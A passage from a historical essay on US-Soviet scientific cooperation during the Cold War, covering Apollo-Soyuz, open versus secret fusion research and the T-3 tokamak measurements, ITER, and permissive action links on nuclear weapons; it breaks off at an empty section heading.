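The last two stories are good evidence that private conversations mattered, but friendship was not the only factor, because Stafford also had a threat to make in both cases. An official letter containing the same threat might have worked too, although the Soviets would have found it harder to give in without embarrassment. The informal setting probably let him deliver bad news without forcing anyone to defend an official position.

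Stafford and Filipchenko once lost their minders by driving evasively around Moscow's ring road. The Americans are said to have appointed a "deputy drunk" for parties, who matched the cosmonauts drink for drink so that the other Americans could stay fairly sober. Some Americans also had to keep their distance from the CIA. Robert Hendricks, a NASA scientist, refused when the agency asked him to report on his Soviet contacts, and recalled that colleagues who agreed soon found that the Soviets told them nothing.

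The study has limits, most of which Fewer and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all the testimony is American, and many of the interviews date from 25 years or more after the flight. People who took part in a famous success may remember the friendships better than the arguments. Both governments had also ordered the project to succeed, so its staff had more reason to get along than people in a voluntary partnership might.

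The comparison is also difficult because informal gatherings accompanied nearly every scheduled meeting, which leaves few official meetings without parties to compare with the rest. One successful case can show that people from rival countries can build trust under surveillance, and can suggest how, but it cannot show that the project would have failed without the parties. Testing that would require studying similar projects that had no informal contact, or that had plenty and failed anyway. The best examples in the study concern candour, access and language, whereas the engineers settled the design of the docking ring mainly through the working groups and their documents. This suggests that the formal system worked better than the label "supervised space" implies.

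### Did the Soviets gain American technology?

Most of the secrets in these stories passed from the Soviets to the Americans. Leonov told Stafford at a restaurant that he had nearly died on the first spacewalk, in 1965, and told another astronaut how far his training for a Moon landing had gone. But critics in the United States worried about what the Soviets would learn. They called the mission a technological giveaway, in which the Soviets would get the benefits of a very expensive Moon programme in return for a handshake. At a joint press conference in June 1975, reporters suggested to the Americans that the Soviets were only there to steal secrets. Stafford graciously answered that he had full faith in his Soviet colleagues, but this did not really address the question.

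Senator William Proxmire, the best-known critic in Congress, was mainly concerned about safety. Two other cosmonauts would be on a space station during the joint flight, and Proxmire cited CIA testimony that the Soviets might struggle to control two missions at once. NASA replied that the Soviets would use separate control centres. The Soviets had also flown a full rehearsal, Soyuz 16, with two cosmonauts in December 1974. Still, the deaths in 1971 and the failures of 1974 and 1975 gave the critics some reason to be uneasy.

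Kraft replied for NASA to the charges about technology in a foreword to Ezell and Ezell's history, calling them unfounded. He wrote that the press had covered the American programme in great detail and that anyone could read about its systems in technical journals. He also argued that no one could build an Apollo after reading a book or visiting a factory, because it had taken many small steps over many years and a large workforce that knew how to run such a programme. Kraft accepted that both sides had learned something, but thought the benefits outweighed any threat.

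Kraft's second argument is weaker than it looks. If the skill needed to build spacecraft lies more in experienced people than in documents, three years of meetings between such people could have spread it. A better defence is that the meetings had a narrow subject, since the engineers discussed docking rings, radios and cabin air, not rockets or missile guidance. In a 1975 working paper for the Defense Department's research agency, quoted by Fewer and colleagues, L. M. Gray noted that the two sides had organised the project "to minimize the transfer of technology in either direction". Gray also found that Soviet spacecraft followed a distinctly Soviet design philosophy, which probably made it harder to copy American parts directly into them.

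If the Soviets did gain something valuable, it was more likely knowledge of how NASA planned, tested and documented a large project, which they had three years to observe. Nobody seems to have measured how much they learned, so a valuable gain is hard to rule out. The Americans also learned a good deal, and they started from much less because the Soviet programme published so little about itself. They saw the inside of Soyuz, visited Baikonur and got the Soviets to admit to failures. On balance, the charge of a giveaway looks weak for military technology and unproven for management.

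Walter Cunningham, a former Apollo astronaut, wrote in 1977 that the mission had been tailor-made for Soviet propaganda. But he also wrote that the Americans had "seen shadows on the wall and imagined monsters", and that the Russians deserved great credit for what they had achieved.

### The flight

Both craft took off on 15 July 1975, Soyuz with Leonov and Valery Kubasov, and Apollo a few hours later with Stafford, Vance Brand and Deke Slayton. They docked two days later with Apollo in the active role. When the hatch opened, Leonov and Stafford shook hands and embraced on worldwide television. The craft stayed docked for about 44 hours while the crews shared meals, exchanged gifts and did experiments. The craft then separated and docked again, this time with Soyuz in the active role. According to Swan, the docking systems worked perfectly both times.

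The most dangerous moment came aboard Apollo, after the joint part of the mission was over, although American critics had worried mostly about Soyuz in the months before the flight. As Apollo descended towards the Pacific, toxic gas from its thrusters entered the cabin through an open vent. Brand briefly lost consciousness, and all three astronauts went to hospital, but they recovered.

The two countries never used the system to rescue anyone. Apollo–Soyuz was the last flight of an Apollo spacecraft, and the United States did not send another crew into space until the first Space Shuttle flew in 1981. The two countries flew no second joint mission before their space agreement lapsed in 1982. But Syromyatnikov's team kept developing the docking ring, and in the 1990s NASA used a Russian-built version to dock the Shuttle with the Mir space station.

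## Fusion research

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. It powers the Sun and supplies much of the force of a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union and the United States both set up programmes in 1951 to control it, at first in secret and partly to make material for bombs. Physicists have since pursued fusion power in two main ways. One holds hot gas in a magnetic field, and by 1958 the governments had opened that research to each other's scientists. The other compresses a small pellet of fuel, and the United States kept much of that work secret until 1993. This difference makes it possible to compare the results of openness and secrecy within one science.

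### Two ways to hold the fuel

The easiest fusion reaction to start combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei form helium and a fast neutron, releasing about 17.5 million electronvolts, millions of times more than a burning molecule does. Both nuclei have a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which takes a temperature of about 100 million °C. At such temperatures electrons break away from their atoms, and the fuel becomes a *plasma*, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons.

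A fusion reactor has to produce heat faster than its plasma loses it. *History of Fusion* (Chuyanov, 2009), a talk by a Russian physicist who took part in some of these events, gives formulas for both rates. Near the right temperature, fusion power grows roughly with n²T², where n is the plasma's density and T is its temperature. The plasma loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ, where τ is how long it keeps its heat. The ratio of power to loss is roughly proportional to n × T × τ, so a reactor needs a high enough product of density, temperature and time.

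In magnetic fusion, physicists try to keep a thin plasma hot for a long time. Charged particles spiral around magnetic field lines instead of crossing them, so a strong field can hold the plasma away from the walls. In pellet fusion, or inertial confinement, physicists try to reach enormous density instead. Lasers or particle beams heat the outside of a tiny pellet, the surface flies off, and the recoil drives the rest inwards. The fuel must burn before it flies apart. If it is 100 billion times denser than a magnetic plasma at the same temperature, it has to hold together for only one hundred-billionth of the time.

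A hydrogen bomb also works by compression. X-rays from its first stage, a fission bomb, compress a separate load of fusion fuel in a process called radiation implosion. Calculating how X-rays compress a pellet therefore involves some of the same physics as designing a weapon, while research on thin plasmas in magnetic fields reveals very little about bombs.

### How magnetic fusion became open

Magnetic fusion nevertheless began as military work, because the neutrons from a fusion reactor could make material for bombs. Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm, who were designing the Soviet hydrogen bomb, planned a ring-shaped reactor in 1950 and 1951. They calculated that it could produce 100 grams of tritium or 8 kilograms of uranium-233 a day. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) concludes that this possibility was the deciding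 factor for the Soviet government. Even top-secret reports used code words, such as "high-altitude goo in a jet" for "high-temperature plasma in a magnetic field". One prominent theorist lost his job in 1952 because he knew someone who had once emigrated.

A few years later, the Soviet Union had much less reason to keep its fusion research secret. It had found other ways to make enough plutonium, and fusion had turned out to be far harder than expected. Soviet plasmas had not exceeded about 300,000 °C. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, began by telling more Soviet scientists about the work at a closed conference in 1955. In April 1956 he accompanied Khrushchev to Britain and lectured at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, on Soviet attempts to start fusion by sending very large currents through gas. At the time, the American programme was still "rigidly secret",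 according to TIME's *Science*, and so was the British one.

Looking back half a century later, Chuyanov says Kurchatov persuaded Khrushchev because the military had lost interest, the problem needed a worldwide effort, and fusion might become humanity's largest source of energy. He leaves out diplomacy. The lecture was part of a state visit meant to improve the Soviet Union's image, and it made the Americans look secretive. But Khrushchev is unlikely to have allowed it if his weapon designers had still needed the work kept secret.

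For the next two years, physicists from the secret programmes met at conferences on other subjects. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet fusion programme, met Lyman Spitzer of Princeton and R. S. Pease, a leader of the British programme, at an astrophysics meeting in Stockholm in 1956. Shafranov and colleagues recall that scientists could recognise others in the field from their talks, even when nobody mentioned fusion.

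The secrecy ended at a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in September 1958, where scientists from several countries presented 105 papers on fusion. Smirnov (2009), in *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990*, writes that the programmes had been working in nearly identical directions, apparently without any leaks. He thinks the conference showed that secrecy was unnecessary, because magnetic devices had no likely use in defence. Artsimovich told the delegates that continued international cooperation was a very important condition for success. Edward Teller, an American designer of the hydrogen bomb and usually a critic of Soviet science policy, was delighted that everyone could now "talk and work together freely".

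Years of secrecy had made each country repeat the others' work, but had also led them to build different machines. The British had developed one type of ring, the Soviets another, and Spitzer a third, the stellarator, which attracted the most attention at the conference. It impressed Kurchatov so much that he pressed his engineers to build stellarators instead of T-3, their next Soviet-style machine. Openness thus nearly ended the project that became the most successful fusion experiment of the next decade. T-3 survived after Vitaly Shafranov and a colleague argued that the Soviet design allowed a wider plasma and a larger heating current.

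In the 1960s, cooperation after Geneva mostly meant comparing results at conferences while each country built its own machines. Joint experiments came later. Even this contact had limits. When American physicists secured a prize for Mikhail Ioffe, who had found a way to stabilise one kind of plasma, the Soviet authorities made him refuse it.

### The doubted results from T-3

T-3 was a *tokamak*, a type of machine descended from Sakharov and Tamm's design. Coils around a ring-shaped chamber produce a strong magnetic field that runs the long way round the ring. Particles drift slowly out of this field, so the operators also drive a large electric current through the plasma, which creates a second field around the current. The combined field lines wind around the ring in a spiral, and the drifts largely cancel out. The current also heats the plasma. A stellarator produces its spiral with the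 shape of the chamber or the coils, so it needs no current in the plasma.

By the mid-1960s, stellarators seemed to follow Bohm's formula, under which a plasma loses its heat faster as it gets hotter. If that were true of every ring-shaped machine, a reactor might be impossible. At a conference in 1965, Artsimovich reported that Soviet tokamaks kept their heat almost ten times longer than the formula allowed. Spitzer, summing up the experiments presented there, said this was not yet proof.

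In August 1968, at a conference near Novosibirsk, Artsimovich announced that T-3 and a smaller tokamak had heated their electrons to more than 10 million °C and held the plasma for 10 to 20 milliseconds. Princeton's stellarator had never passed one million degrees or one millisecond. Chuyanov, who worked at Artsimovich's institute, recalled in ITER's *August 1968* that the Soviet figures were deliberately lower than the instruments had shown, but that many people still could not believe them.

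Melvin Gottlieb, the director of the Princeton laboratory and one of the sceptics, told Artsimovich that he must have measured "runaway" electrons. The electric field that drives a tokamak's current can accelerate a few electrons to very high speeds while the rest stay much cooler. In one of their methods, the Soviet researchers deduced the temperature from how far the plasma's pressure weakened the magnetic field inside it. This measures the combined energy of all the particles, so a few runaways might have made the plasma seem hotter than it was.

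Artsimovich invited Pease, who by then directed Britain's fusion laboratory at Culham, to send a team to Moscow and measure the temperature independently.

### How scattered light shows temperature

Hughes (1962), in *A New Method for the Determination of Plasma Electron Temperature and Density*, had proposed shining a laser into a plasma and studying the light that its electrons scatter. A laser produces light of almost exactly one wavelength. An electron moving towards the light or the detector shifts the scattered light to a shorter wavelength, and one moving away shifts it to a longer one. This is the Doppler effect, which also changes the pitch of a passing siren. Electrons in a hot plasma move fast in every direction, so the scattered light spreads over a range of wavelengths. The hotter the plasma, the wider the spread:

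Δλ ≈ 2λ sin(θ/2) √(kT/mc²)

Here λ is the laser's wavelength and θ the angle between the beam and the direction of the detector. The ratio under the square root compares the electrons' thermal energy, kT, with the energy equivalent of an electron's mass, mc², which is 511 keV (thousand electronvolts). A temperature of 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. For a ruby laser and a detector at 90 degrees:

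1. The wavelength is 694 nanometres (nm) and the sine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so 2λ sin(θ/2) is about 981 nm.
2. At 1 keV the ratio kT/mc² is 1/511, or 0.00196, and its square root is 0.044. This means that a typical electron's speed along any one line is 4.4 percent of the speed of light, or about 13,000 kilometres a second.
3. Multiplying 981 nm by 0.0442 gives about 43 nm.

Roughly two-thirds of the scattered light should then fall within 43 nm of the laser's wavelength. At one million degrees, the highest temperature Princeton had reached, it would fall within only about 13 nm. The method could also answer Gottlieb's objection, because a few runaway electrons in a cool plasma would add a little light far from the laser's wavelength, but most of the light would stay in a narrow band.

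The measurement was difficult because electrons scatter so little light. At T-3's density, each centimetre of plasma scattered roughly one photon in 100 billion, and the detectors had to distinguish those photons from the plasma's own glow.

### The British in Moscow

Culham's physicists had been applying laser scattering to fusion plasmas for about five years. They were also easier for both sides to trust as judges than Princeton's physicists, who had built their programme around the rival design. Even so, the trip needed top-level clearance, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *Mission to Moscow*. Chuyanov went to Culham in exchange.

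ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* lists the team's five members as the physicists Nicol Peacock, Derek Robinson, Mike Forrest and Peter Wilcock, and the technician Harry Jones. They arrived with five tonnes of equipment and set up in the spring of 1969. They had to open the ring to fit windows, protect the laser from vibration and align its beam, and their hosts grew impatient with the delays. Forrest remembered that most of the laboratory looked crude, but that he occasionally saw sophisticated equipment, which he assumed was military.

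By early August the team had fired its laser into 88 plasma discharges. Robinson reported the results at a meeting in Dubna that year, and *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) appeared in *Nature* in November. It reported electron temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, which agreed with measurements from other techniques wherever a direct comparison was possible. Chuyanov remembers the true figures as almost twice as good as the Soviet claims. The paper's summary mentions only agreement, but the measurements could have exceeded the claims if Artsimovich had understated the Soviet results.

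The British result was much stronger evidence than Dorothy Horstmann's report on the Soviet polio trials ten years earlier, because the Culham team used its own instrument on the actual machine and could repeat the measurement dozens of times.

T-3 was still far from a reactor. The nuclei, which do the fusing, were at 300 to 400 electronvolts, cooler than the electrons. The product of the plasma's density, its temperature and the time it kept its heat was more than ten thousand times too small for a reactor. But T-3 had exceeded the apparent limit on that time, which mattered more at that stage than the temperature record.

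American laboratories quickly turned to tokamaks. Princeton converted its largest stellarator into one, which matched T-3's results within about six months. Shafranov and colleagues write that several American and European laboratories closed other lines of research. In 1975 the Kurchatov Institute and Princeton each began operating a large new tokamak. The Princeton machine later heated its plasma to about 8 keV.

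In this case the useful technology went from east to west. The United States got a better design that it had not paid to develop, and the Soviets got recognition and a worldwide effort to improve their machine. Neither government gave up a military advantage. No company or ministry had fusion profits to lose either, since a working power station was decades away.

### The 1973 agreement and its critics

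American and Soviet fusion scientists were already visiting each other under the general exchange agreements when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ten-year atomic energy agreement in June 1973. It covered fusion, nuclear reactors and research on the fundamental properties of matter. When a joint committee agreed on a programme the next year, Physics Today predicted that the programme would interest physicists even more than Apollo–Soyuz. A later memorandum, published by the Department of Energy, put magnetic fusion under a committee on which each country had one vote and either could block a project.

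Each country could learn from the other's research. In 1978, for example, the Soviets started T-7, the first large tokamak with superconducting coils. Superconductors carry current without resistance, so a reactor could run its magnets for long periods without wasting much power. Washington cut scientific exchanges after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but by 1983 the atomic energy agreement was the third most active American science exchange with the Soviet Union, after those on the environment and health.

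The agreement was due to expire on 21 June 1983. Memoranda in the Reagan Library record what different parts of the American government wanted:

| Who | Position in June 1983 |
| --- | --- |
| Department of Energy | Renew for five years, because American science had gained substantially |
| State Department | Renew for three years with an option on two more, and review each exchange |
| Intelligence agencies | Renew for three years with an option on two more, but allow only theory and data analysis |
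| White House science office | Doubtful of the scientific gains, and worried that the exchanges were passing technology to the Soviets |
| John Lenczowski, National Security Council staff | Renew, but find a way to control the private visits that official exchanges encourage |

The intelligence agencies were mainly worried about Soviet access to American equipment and diagnostics, the instruments used to measure a plasma. They did not want to end the visits, because they also expected the United States to gain a good deal of intelligence from them. Instead, they proposed limiting the visits to theory and data analysis. This would have reduced the risk, but it would also have prevented American and Soviet physicists from bringing diagnostics to each other's machines, as foreigners had done in the most valuable exchange in the history of fusion.

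Lenczowski objected more broadly that every renewed agreement revived the habits of détente and encouraged universities and other private groups to arrange their own exchanges, over which the government had little control. He wanted stricter visa rules to keep out Soviet intelligence officers and propagandists. Safeguards on an official project could not fully address his objection, because it concerned contacts outside the project.

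The State Department also had a humanitarian argument for extending the agreement. Sakharov, whose ideas had led to the tokamak, was by then a dissident in internal exile, and visiting American physicists could raise his case with their Soviet colleagues. His wife asked American diplomats to extend it for this reason.

On 23 June the White House told the State Department that President Reagan agreed to the renewal. According to the memorandum in the Reagan Library, he wanted several agencies to review each exchange to protect sensitive technology. He did not limit the exchanges to theory. Earlier American policy on exchanges had worked in much the same way, with senior officials approving a general agreement and lower-level officials arguing over each visit.

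### From INTOR to ITER

By then the two countries were also designing a reactor together, on paper. Tokamaks keep their heat better as they get larger, so physicists could not use a small, cheap model to test whether a reactor would work. Sharing the cost of a large tokamak was an obvious solution.

The first proposal came in 1978, when the Soviet Union suggested that several countries build an experimental tokamak reactor under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear energy, and offered a site on Soviet territory. Physics Today's *Joint fusion projects* prints part of the proposal. A planning group under Pease recommended something more modest, a study by 12 to 16 experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Western Europe. The study became INTOR, the International Tokamak Reactor, and its steering committee first met in Vienna that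 November.

The Americans were careful not to promise much. Edwin Kintner, who ran their fusion programme, said the experts were only trying to work out what such a machine might look like and whether it was worth building. Discussion of a site had not gone beyond the "coffee-klatsch" stage. This caution made INTOR easy to agree to. The participants could contribute calculations and experimental results from home, the IAEA provided a neutral host, and nobody had to ship sensitive equipment or commit money to construction. Chuyanov describes the resulting concept as very close to the reactor the partners eventually chose.

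Fusion research gained political support in November 1985, when Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva and called for an international effort to develop fusion as an inexhaustible source of energy "for the benefit of mankind". The two leaders disagreed about almost every weapon under discussion, but fusion was a safe subject because it was peaceful and scientists had already done the preparatory work. The 1983 arguments about technology transfer still applied, however, and would be stronger for a real reactor than they had been for INTOR, because the partners would need to share engineering as well as theory.

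Cost, however, gave the Americans a reason to cooperate. Porro reported in *Solitary Fusion Effort Too Costly, U.S. Told* that the Department of Energy and Congress's technology office had told a congressional hearing the country could not afford to reach its fusion goals alone. They said it would need an "unprecedented degree of collaboration" with Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union.

The new project was called ITER, originally short for International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor. Wilkie's *International Team Plans Fusion Test* described a first phase in which 40 scientists would spend three years and $180 million on a design. The main dispute, over where they should work, was between the Americans and their European allies rather than with the Soviet Union. The Americans wanted the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which also designed nuclear weapons. The Europeans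 wanted Garching, near Munich, and won after the participants had rejected Vienna as a compromise.

Design work began in 1988, and the first plan allowed for construction to start as early as 1993. The partners took much longer than that:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1988–90 | Conceptual design at Garching |
| 1992–99 | Engineering design at Garching, San Diego and Naka in Japan |
| Late 1990s | The United States leaves; Europe, Japan and Russia continue |
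| 1999–2001 | Designers shrink the machine to save money |
| June 2005 | The partners choose Cadarache in France as the site |
| November 2006 | Seven partners sign the agreement to build it |

The original machine was meant to reach ignition, when a plasma keeps itself hot without outside heating. The smaller redesign has a lower goal, which is to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power it receives. The United States had rejoined by the time of the 2006 agreement, and the other partners were the European Union, Russia, Japan, South Korea, India and China.

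ITER survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and the temporary departure of the United States, its two original sponsors, and Russia remained a partner after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But the reactor is still unfinished, four decades after the Geneva summit. Governments stayed in the project because they needed to share the cost, but sharing it also required a great deal of negotiation.

### The secret half of fusion

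Pellet fusion developed under stricter secrecy rules than magnetic fusion. In July 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set out in its *WNP-35 Classification Bulletin Lasers and Thermonuclear Burn* (1970) that calculations or experiments on using lasers to implode material to high compression were secret, while confining or compressing a plasma solely with electromagnetic fields was unclassified.

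The AEC relaxed the rules somewhat in May 1972, but Physics Today reported that most of the programme remained classified. It also reported that Nikolai Basov's group in Moscow appeared to be two to three years ahead of everyone else in the large lasers that pellet fusion needed. The reason for the secrecy was the hydrogen bomb, not an American lead in lasers.

Some exchange was still possible. In 1974, scientists from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, gave a talk in Novosibirsk on using electron beams to implode pellets. Problems arose when a Soviet scientist disclosed more than an American was allowed to.

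In the summer of 1976 Leonid Rudakov of the Kurchatov Institute toured American fusion laboratories and described his group's experiments, which turned the energy of an electron beam into X-rays and used the X-rays to implode the fuel. This was a form of radiation implosion, which the United States still treated as secret. The journal *Science* reported that after Rudakov left, officials at each laboratory got calls from Washington urging them to keep the talk quiet and to say nothing about how important it was.

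The main record of the episode is a set of 1979 letters between two American physicists, which Morland (2002) published in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* after the government had declassified them. Howard Morland had written a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works, and the government had gone to court to stop its publication. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, supported the government. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at Livermore, thought the secret was already out and used the Rudakov affair as his main evidence.

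The calls from Washington could not have achieved much. Rudakov's group had published its method in a Soviet physics journal that August, and an American trade magazine described it in September. In October, *Science* reported that officials wanted the method kept quiet, so anyone looking for hints about hydrogen bombs now knew to study it.

The secrecy also put American scientists in an awkward position abroad. In 1977 Kidder was advising the fusion institute at Garching when a German physicist described X-ray implosion to him in detail. The physicist knew that the Americans classified the idea and asked whether his institute should pursue or avoid it. Kidder said he could not comment on the use of X-rays. Livermore's classification officer, Arthur Thomas, then wrote to Washington that scientists in Japan and Canada probably also knew about the idea. He doubted it was wise to wait for others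 to publish before admitting any knowledge of it, but saw no "obvious best action".

Bethe's best argument was that the secrecy had little to do with Moscow, which had tested a hydrogen bomb long before. He was worried about countries such as South Africa, Argentina, India and Brazil, whose scientists might not find the central idea on their own. France had excellent physicists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, but still needed eight years to get there from its first atomic bomb (Bethe wrote ten, misremembering the date of the first test). Bethe doubted that a weapons scientist elsewhere would connect a few scattered articles. He accepted that a hydrogen bomb took much more than an idea, but believed in "defense in depth", with secrecy as the first line.

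Kidder answered that any government serious about building a hydrogen bomb would search the literature, find the articles at once, and pay special attention to anything the Americans called classified. France's delay might have had other causes, he argued, and its scientists did not have Rudakov's disclosure to read. He also thought secrecy gave a false sense of security, because the real barrier was getting plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments should concentrate on controlling.

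In his last note, Bethe wrote that Kidder was right about the article in *Science* and about an encyclopaedia diagram of the bomb, though not about France. Kidder took this as a concession that the secret had already been public. The note is too short to show that Bethe had changed his mind about the value of secrecy in general, but Kidder had the better case on whether this secret was already public. Once the Soviets had published, American secrecy could no longer keep the idea from a competent foreign government, yet it still prevented American scientists from discussing their own work.

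The affair also fed suspicion of the Soviets. *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, a 1977 press article that the CIA kept in its files, cited what Rudakov had revealed on his tour as one of the signs that Moscow might be able to build a particle-beam weapon. A result he had presented openly was treated as evidence of a secret programme, partly because the same beams might have had more than one use.

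In December 1993, the Department of Energy declassified more of the laser fusion programme under an openness policy introduced by Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary. *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (Physics Today, 1994) reports the department's observation that foreign researchers were publishing their own work, which often duplicated American results that nobody outside the programme had seen. Thomas had warned of this 16 years earlier.

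Some of the concern was justified, and it persists. The National Academies' *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013), which examined pellet fusion as a power source, devoted a chapter to the risk that such plants could help countries develop nuclear weapons. By contrast, under the American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Subpart B*, officials are to start by presuming that magnetic fusion technology is unclassified.

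Physicists in the open half of fusion research also formed friendships that proved useful elsewhere. In the 1980s Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, worked with a committee of Soviet scientists who opposed the nuclear arms race. Its chairman and deputy chairman were both fusion physicists. In *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, he said he thought this was because fusion was the most open area of physics internationally.

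## Safety locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming it without a code. The United States began fitting these locks to its own weapons in the early 1960s and let the Soviet Union know about them. Very little passed between the two countries, and the records are thin. Fusion physicists could talk freely once magnetic fusion had no obvious use in a bomb, but this help concerned the weapons at the centre of the rivalry.

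### How the locks work

A nuclear weapon explodes only if several steps happen in the right order, and the first locks blocked one of them. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described two kinds in a memorandum attached to *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). On most bombs and longer-range missile warheads, an electromechanical switch would keep the weapon from working until the switch received a preset number. On bombs that were hard to convert, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. Troops would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

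Early electromechanical locks had four-digit codes, which allow 10,000 combinations. A thief who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later American locks have six or twelve digits and shut down after a few wrong attempts. With six digits and five attempts, the thief's chance of guessing the code would be one in 200,000.

Someone with tools and enough knowledge might instead open the weapon and wire around the lock. American designers therefore buried later locks deep inside the weapon, and some of these locks disable the weapon if anyone tampers with them. This made the locks much harder to defeat, but also much harder to explain to a foreigner without describing the weapon.

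A permissive action link protects against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Other devices are supposed to keep a bomb from exploding in accidents such as a fire or a plane crash.

### Why the United States installed them

American officials worried about both dangers. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons lost a wing over North Carolina. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records a discussion of that crash and of how an accident could lead to war. If a bomb went off by accident at the airfield next to the bomber force's headquarters near Omaha, a commander at an air base 40 miles away might see the mushroom cloud and conclude that the Soviets had attacked.

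The case for locks rested mainly on the American weapons in Europe. Some of these were for aircraft and missiles that belonged to other members of NATO, the Western military alliance, including missiles in Italy and Turkey. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the last:

| Aim | Wiesner's view in May 1962 |
| --- | --- |
| Stop a mentally ill individual | Partly achieved already; locks would probably settle it |
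| Meet legal and political requirements for American control | Outside the scope of the review |
| Stop unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle | Locks would certainly deter it |
| Make a stolen or captured weapon useless | Not fully possible until weapons could destroy themselves |

Wiesner gave Kennedy five options. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only the allied weapons on the highest alert. The most expensive, at $23.4 million, covered every American nuclear weapon sent to the European theatre, including those for aircraft on carriers. Kennedy chose this last option on 6 June 1962.

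The military feared that a lock might fail, or that the code might not arrive, just when troops needed the weapon. Wiesner replied that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. He added that in an emergency, headquarters could give the combination to the American officer guarding the weapon, who could then use the weapon as quickly as before. This answer probably made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant they might be open in a crisis, when the risk of misuse was greatest.

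The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the European programme top priority in March 1963. The missiles based in the United States took longer. In August, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put locks on Minuteman, the main American intercontinental missile. The United States was therefore telling the Soviet Union about a safeguard that it had not finished installing on its own weapons.

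### Why Americans might want Soviet locks

A Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission would probably have aimed it at the United States or one of its allies, so Soviet locks would have protected Americans too. The locks would not have stopped an attack that Soviet leaders ordered, which was what most American planners feared.

Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, writes that the Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba during the crisis had no technical safeguards against unauthorised use. Moscow relied instead on orders to the Soviet commander there, General Issa Pliev, not to use them without its permission. The Soviet defence minister had considered letting Pliev use short-range nuclear missiles against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, but never signed the order.

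On 26 October 1962 Pliev told Moscow that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and asked for authority to prepare the missiles for launch if American troops landed. Moscow refused, and Pliev obeyed. To disobey, he would have needed help from soldiers all along the chain of command, because the warheads were stored separately from the missiles, but no device would have stopped them. Americans learned most of this only after the Cold War.

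### What Moscow learned

The best-documented channel was a public speech that John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, gave in December 1962 at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Anyone in Moscow who read it could learn that the United States was putting coded locks on its weapons, and why. American and Soviet scientists could also discuss the locks informally at the Pugwash conferences on disarmament, but there is little record of what they said about them.

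Engineers who are given the idea of a lock but not its design learn that a rival with similar weapons thinks a lock is possible and worth the risk of a failure in wartime. That might help them win an argument with their own generals, but they would still have to work out where to put the lock, how to connect it and how someone might get around it. There is no good evidence that Americans gave the Soviets drawings or hardware in the early 1960s, and the Americans had an obvious reason not to, since the same details would have helped anyone trying to use a captured American bomb.

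The Soviets shared little in return. Podvig (2025) notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that they never tried to explain the basic principles of their nuclear command system to the United States, although it was built around retaliation and had several features that might have reassured Americans.

### Did the Soviets copy the idea?

The Soviet Union adopted locks, and the timing is consistent with American influence. According to Kramer, in the second half of the 1960s it began fitting its long-range missiles with electronic devices to prevent unauthorised use, and its short-range weapons had them by the early to mid-1970s.

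But Moscow had its own good reasons for the change. Kramer does not mention American help and attributes the change largely to the Cuban missile crisis, when Soviet leaders had seen how easily they might lose control of their nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders also became much less willing to share control of these weapons with their Eastern European allies.

Changes in the missiles were probably just as important. Podvig explains that Soviet control had always been centralised, at first because specialists had to assemble each weapon from parts. Later, a separate branch of the Defence Ministry kept the warheads in storage, and early missiles stood on duty without them. Keeping the warheads and missiles apart served as a crude lock. This was no longer possible with the missiles that the Soviets put in silos in the second half of the 1960s, which had to be ready to fire and carried their warheads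 all the time.

Soviet engineers then designed a new command system, aiming to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In peacetime the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the country's leaders sent a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels that would carry the order. Much of the barrier was therefore in the command network, whereas the American programme in Europe had put locks on individual weapons. The Soviets may have borrowed the general idea, but they seem to have worked out much of the engineering themselves.

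Some accounts say that the United States offered the Soviets its lock technology in 1971, the year the two governments signed an agreement to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. By Kramer's dates, the offer came too late to explain the Soviet devices on long-range missiles, though it might have influenced the work on short-range weapons.

McNaughton's speech may have helped Soviet officials who already wanted locks, but it seems unlikely to have been decisive, because Soviet leaders strongly wanted central control anyway. Soviet archives might settle the question, but most of the relevant files are closed.

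### Ding's explanation

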